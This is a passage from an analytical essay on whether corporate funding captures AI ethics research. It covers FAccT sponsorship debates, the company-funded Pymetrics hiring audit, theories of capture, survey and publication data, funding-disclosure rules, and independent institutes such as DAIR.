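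She and Goldenfein had also discussed whether withdrawing from the UCLA conference was just virtue signalling, an idea she thought was dangerous. "I don't think every publicly made moral decision is a performance," she said, and she pointed to the protests over Maven and Gebru as times when people had more power than usual to change things. Her argument defends withdrawing in general, but she had no place at the conference to give up herself. She had, however, refused an earlier panel on tech worker organising because she considered another speaker a white supremacist, and the university cancelled the event.

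Irani gave the better defence. She said her own bright line was capitalism, so turning down Koch was worth doing only if it brought the end of capitalism closer. She thought it might, because people who draw a line discuss why it is there and what other lines they need, and they learn that they can withdraw their labour. People who could not agree even on Koch would never agree on funders that seemed friendlier. On this view, a line's inconsistency with the rest of someone's funding matters less if more lines follow. One conference with at least three withdrawals is not enough to show whether they do.

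Barocas and Hildebrandt opposed detailed written criteria. They expected these to exclude some sponsors unfairly, miss others, and leave committees with "legalistic nitpicking". They also feared that a company that passed the test would advertise the fact. They preferred to state that accepting money implies no endorsement, let the organisers choose sponsors, and hold a vote if two committee members objected. But they conceded that committees voting this way may reject only companies that have been in the news, as the votes against Google and Meta suggested.

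Goldenfein's example was the 2019 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. Its organisers first defended taking money from Palantir, a data company that works for ICE, by saying their policy gave sponsors no influence. They dropped Palantir after enough scholars protested, and Goldenfein thought this happened in spite of the policy.

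## How later research bears on the charge of corporate capture

Young and colleagues, like Steinhoff, cite "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" only in passing and make their own case about corporate capture. They argue that companies use FAccT to certify their good behaviour, while Steinhoff argues that companies get useful research out of the field.

### The Pymetrics audit

Young and colleagues build their case on "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms", a paper that Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and seven co-authors published at FAccT in 2021. It is an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Applicants do tasks similar to IQ test questions. A model trained on the answers of workers the employer considers successful then scores how closely each applicant resembles them.

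The auditors checked the software against the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines from 1978. Under this rule, if 50% of the group with the highest pass rate get through, at least 40% of every other racial, ethnic or sex group should too. The software met this standard.

Pymetrics had funded Wilson's team and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. The authors disclosed the funding and the audit's limits in the published version. But FAccT's reviewers read an anonymous version and may not have known about the funding.

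According to Young and colleagues, the auditors argued that cooperation gave them source code and design details that companies normally guard as intellectual property. The auditors also said that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. Their argument is a serious one, because software that only employers can buy is much harder for outsiders to test than a facial recognition product, which they can test by feeding it photographs.

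Access makes the result more credible, but it doesn't justify the choice of question. The four-fifths rule cannot show whether the tasks measure anything a job requires, or what a rejected applicant can do about a bad score. Young and colleagues complain that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. This is slightly unfair, because the company chose the definition as the test but took it from federal guidelines. Young and colleagues concede that the result might have been the same without the money, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. How much weight that doubt deserves depends largely on whether the contract let the researchers publish a bad result, which Young and colleagues do not discuss.

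Young and colleagues also object to how Pymetrics used the audit. The company advertised its product as "independently audited", although the auditors cited a definition that requires external auditors to have no formal ties to the company. Young and colleagues say that Pymetrics also used FAccT's acceptance of the paper in its marketing, but they date the company page they cite to May 2020, ten months before the conference, so it is poor evidence for that claim. Their stronger point is that FAccT publishes company-funded and critical studies in the same proceedings, with the same standing, so critics who publish there lend credibility to work they would never endorse.

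They propose three remedies:

1. FAccT should lead its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery, in building a registry of funding for whole labs and departments, since individual researchers often do not know where their department's money comes from.
2. It should bring in many more activists, perhaps as a majority of those taking part, and pay some of them to explain what they would want from a conference.
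3. It should make room for open conflict, for example through formal debates. This idea comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that a false consensus always favours those with power.

For the second remedy, they point to a 2022 conference on social media in South Asia and Africa, where one speaker was Gulalai Ismail, a Pashtun activist whom the Pakistani government had forcibly disappeared in 2019. She credited an online campaign with her release, but described how the same kind of amplification had exposed girls in a dancing video to murder. An error rate would not measure either effect.

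None of the three remedies would stop FAccT from taking company money, so they are milder than the bright lines Abdurahman wanted.

### Ethics research as a resource for companies

Steinhoff starts from a premise he finds in both Karl Marx and the free-market economist Milton Friedman, that a company's purpose is profit and ethics has no place in that purpose. He concludes that AI companies and ethics are irreconcilable, which leaves researchers who make a living from AI ethics with two options. They can admit that the problem has no solution, which would make their work pointless and put off industry funders, or they can study the kinds of ethics that companies can afford.

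He calls the result a "subordinated innovation network", a term he takes from Cecilia Rikap's work on monopolies over knowledge. In such a network, a company indirectly steers the research of a scattered group of people and organisations, many of them not on its payroll, and uses the results for its own ends. His model is open-source software, which anyone may use but which benefits large companies most. In AI ethics, he expects companies to benefit after a public backlash, when they need small changes that will calm their critics without interrupting data collection.

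Steinhoff's paper is theoretical, and he calls for empirical work to follow. His best figures come from Rikap and a co-author, who found that Google had written papers with 3,397 other organisations by 2019 but shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications. These figures cover all of Google's research. Steinhoff does not trace any ethics method from a university into a profitable product.

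One of Steinhoff's own examples fits his theory badly. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, after the team had raised concerns about an image generator and while executives were hurrying to get OpenAI's models to customers. If ethics research were so useful to companies, Microsoft would have had a reason to keep the team. Steinhoff could answer that outsiders supply the same ideas more cheaply, but then hiring ethicists and firing them would both confirm the theory, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

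### Company presence and its effects

Most of the evidence gathered since 2020 shows that company money and staff are present in AI research, but much less of it shows that they change what researchers find.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* has the best data on what the field publishes. It covers 526 papers from the FAccT and AI, Ethics, and Society conferences between 2018 and 2021, and two people independently coded 91% of them. Unequal effects on people went unmentioned in 40% of the papers and came up only in passing in another 31%. The share with a substantial discussion of such effects rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

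Most of that improvement came from the sister conference. At FAccT, the share of papers that ignored unequal effects rose from 12% in the first year (only two papers) to 32% in 2019, then fell to 22% in 2021. If the charge of capture were true, authors with company funding should have neglected these harms more than authors without it. The review cannot be used to test this because the reviewers did not record who had funded each paper.

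For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Forty-two answered the open questions about FAccT's failings and how to fix them. Industry influence was a major theme in their answers, though the researchers do not report how many raised it. One respondent wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". The Grey Hoodie Project had raised the possibility of this kind of influence, but this is one person's account from a survey that 6.5% of recipients answered. Another respondent hoped FAccT would find a way for industry researchers to contribute, because many of them were good.

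Laufer and colleagues also cite Abdurahman's 2019 essay among earlier warnings about the field, such as the complaint that it concentrated on a few narrow topics. They analyzed FAccT papers and found support for that complaint, as machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out policy and governance. Companies may well prefer this focus, but a conference founded largely by computer scientists might have developed it without corporate influence.

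The figures for machine learning as a whole are more dramatic. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, collected several of them:

- In the United States and Canada, 70% of new PhDs in AI-related fields went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.
- At two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, the share of papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19.
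- Seven of the twelve members of the NeurIPS board in 2025 had company affiliations.

The second figure needs correcting because it comes from an earlier study of 100 highly cited papers, so it describes the most influential work and not everything the conferences published. Google employees co-wrote 167 of the 1,428 papers at NeurIPS in 2019, or about 12%. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that companies have pushed the field towards ever larger general-purpose models because they own the data and computers that such models need. This is plausible, and controlling the equipment may matter more than sponsoring a conference. But their argument is about the people who build AI, and figures on who does the research don't show what the same people would have studied elsewhere.

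In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies gain influence over AI regulation, including lobbying, sponsoring research and ethics washing. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing law.

The total is weak evidence of how common capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The two readers of each article picked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases before discussing their disagreements. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their list is a good guide to what a study of AI ethics research could look for.

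The best evidence that money changes findings comes from medicine. Young and colleagues cite a review of research on drug trials, which found that company sponsorship made published results more favourable to the sponsor. Even rigorous trials could mislead, because companies published selectively and interpreted the results in their own favour. Medical researchers could establish this because they had many comparable trials with known sponsors, but AI ethics has no similar body of studies.

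The evidence in AI ethics is instead the dispute over which Gebru lost her job. It leaves no doubt that Google tried to change what its researchers published. But the disputed paper came out anyway, and the pressure was on Google's own employees, so the dispute doesn't show that professors with Google grants come under the same pressure.

FAccT also published both Young and colleagues' attack on its sponsors and the 2026 study, which criticises companies for sponsoring such conferences. A fully captured conference would be unlikely to publish either. Young and colleagues answer this with an argument from the theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, who say that academic critics strengthen the institutions they criticise by taking part in them. The argument may be partly right, but it has the same weakness as Steinhoff's theory, because nothing FAccT published could count as evidence against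 it.

### Ethics bashing and ethics offices

In early 2020, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", or dismissing ethics as such because companies misuse the word. She agreed that companies use talk of ethics to avoid regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. But she saw moral philosophy as a way to examine whether any practice is justified, including a company's decision to set up an ethics board. In her view, people who reject ethics because of ethics washing lose the means to explain why ethics washing is wrong.

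This is a good argument against some critics of the field, but it doesn't apply much to Abdurahman. Her objection to putting people in cages is itself a moral argument, and in 2020 she was attacking a profession. Even Steinhoff, who calls current AI ethics a dead end, wants a different AI ethics that does not put the needs of capital first.

A more practical defence is that ethics work inside a company can succeed if the people doing it have power. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) take three conditions for this from a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. An ethics office must help the company deal with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central, meaning that the company's main work would soon suffer if the office closed. An office has some real power if it meets all three conditions and is merely symbolic otherwise, even if its staff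 are sincere.

Their example of a symbolic office is the outside council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise on its AI principles. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and could only make recommendations, and no product depended on the council. Google dissolved it after nine days because of objections to its membership.

Gebru's team would probably have failed the third test as well, because Google removed both of the team's leaders within three months and went on developing language models. But the team mainly did research, so it may not have been an ethics office in this sense.

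Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office can become central when customers, regulators or powerful insiders give the company strong reasons not to ignore ethics. These insiders could be investors or workers who are hard to replace, such as the engineers who refused to build Google's air gap. Their defence of company ethics is therefore more demanding than it first seems, because the office's power comes largely from pressure it does not control. They also admit that a powerful office may apply its principles only when convenient, or help to cover up misconduct. They suggest that investigators ask whether an office can block a project and whether it has ever done so, though companies can usually decline to answer.

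### Disclosure and independence by 2026

FAccT's funding rules became stricter and then apparently looser. In 2022, its funding sources disclosure required authors with accepted papers to name anyone who had directly funded the research. From 2023, they also had to state what part each funder and employer had played in designing the study, handling the data, interpreting the results and approving the text. The detailed version also covered authors' other financial interests over the previous 36 months.

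By March 2026, the author guide from FAccT (2026) required only one closing statement, on the use of generative AI. Authors who left it out risked rejection without review. They "may" add acknowledgements and a statement of competing interests, where funders would be named. The August guide from FAccT (2026) sets the same rules for the next year's conference. Unless FAccT asks for funding details elsewhere, such as when authors submit final versions, funding disclosure has become optional again.

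Even under the strict rule, reviewers of the Pymetrics audit would not have seen a funding statement, because authors disclosed their funding only after acceptance. The rule would have been more useful to later researchers, who could have used several years of compulsory statements to compare the findings of company-funded papers with those of other papers, as medical researchers did with drug trials. Optional statements are much less useful for this, because authors with the most serious conflicts of interest can leave them out.

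Young and colleagues disclosed that Young had been an intern at Microsoft Research and that the authors had a social tie to the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics. Neither fact refutes their criticism of the audit, but disclosure lets readers take both into account.

Young, one of the critics, later joined FAccT's Executive Committee. FAccT's disclosure (2022), which the committee has since updated, lists six members, three of whom had received research money from Google, Amazon or OpenAI. All six said that no funder or employer had ever instructed them on a committee decision.

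Gebru chose to work outside the technology companies. In December 2021, a year after Google forced her out, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Hanna left Google to join it in early 2022. In 2025 Hanna and Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on the disputed paper, published *The AI Con*, a book attacking the industry's hype about AI.

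No vice president of a technology company can order DAIR's researchers to withdraw a paper, whereas disclosure alone leaves that danger in place. But DAIR has to satisfy foundations instead. It also lacks the access that the Pymetrics auditors gained by cooperating, so its researchers depend more on public information and on workers willing to talk. And it can employ only a few people, while FAccT received a record 985 submissions in 2026, up from 812 the year before (FAccT, 2026). Most of the researchers behind those submissions will keep working for universities and companies whose design and funders they did not choose.
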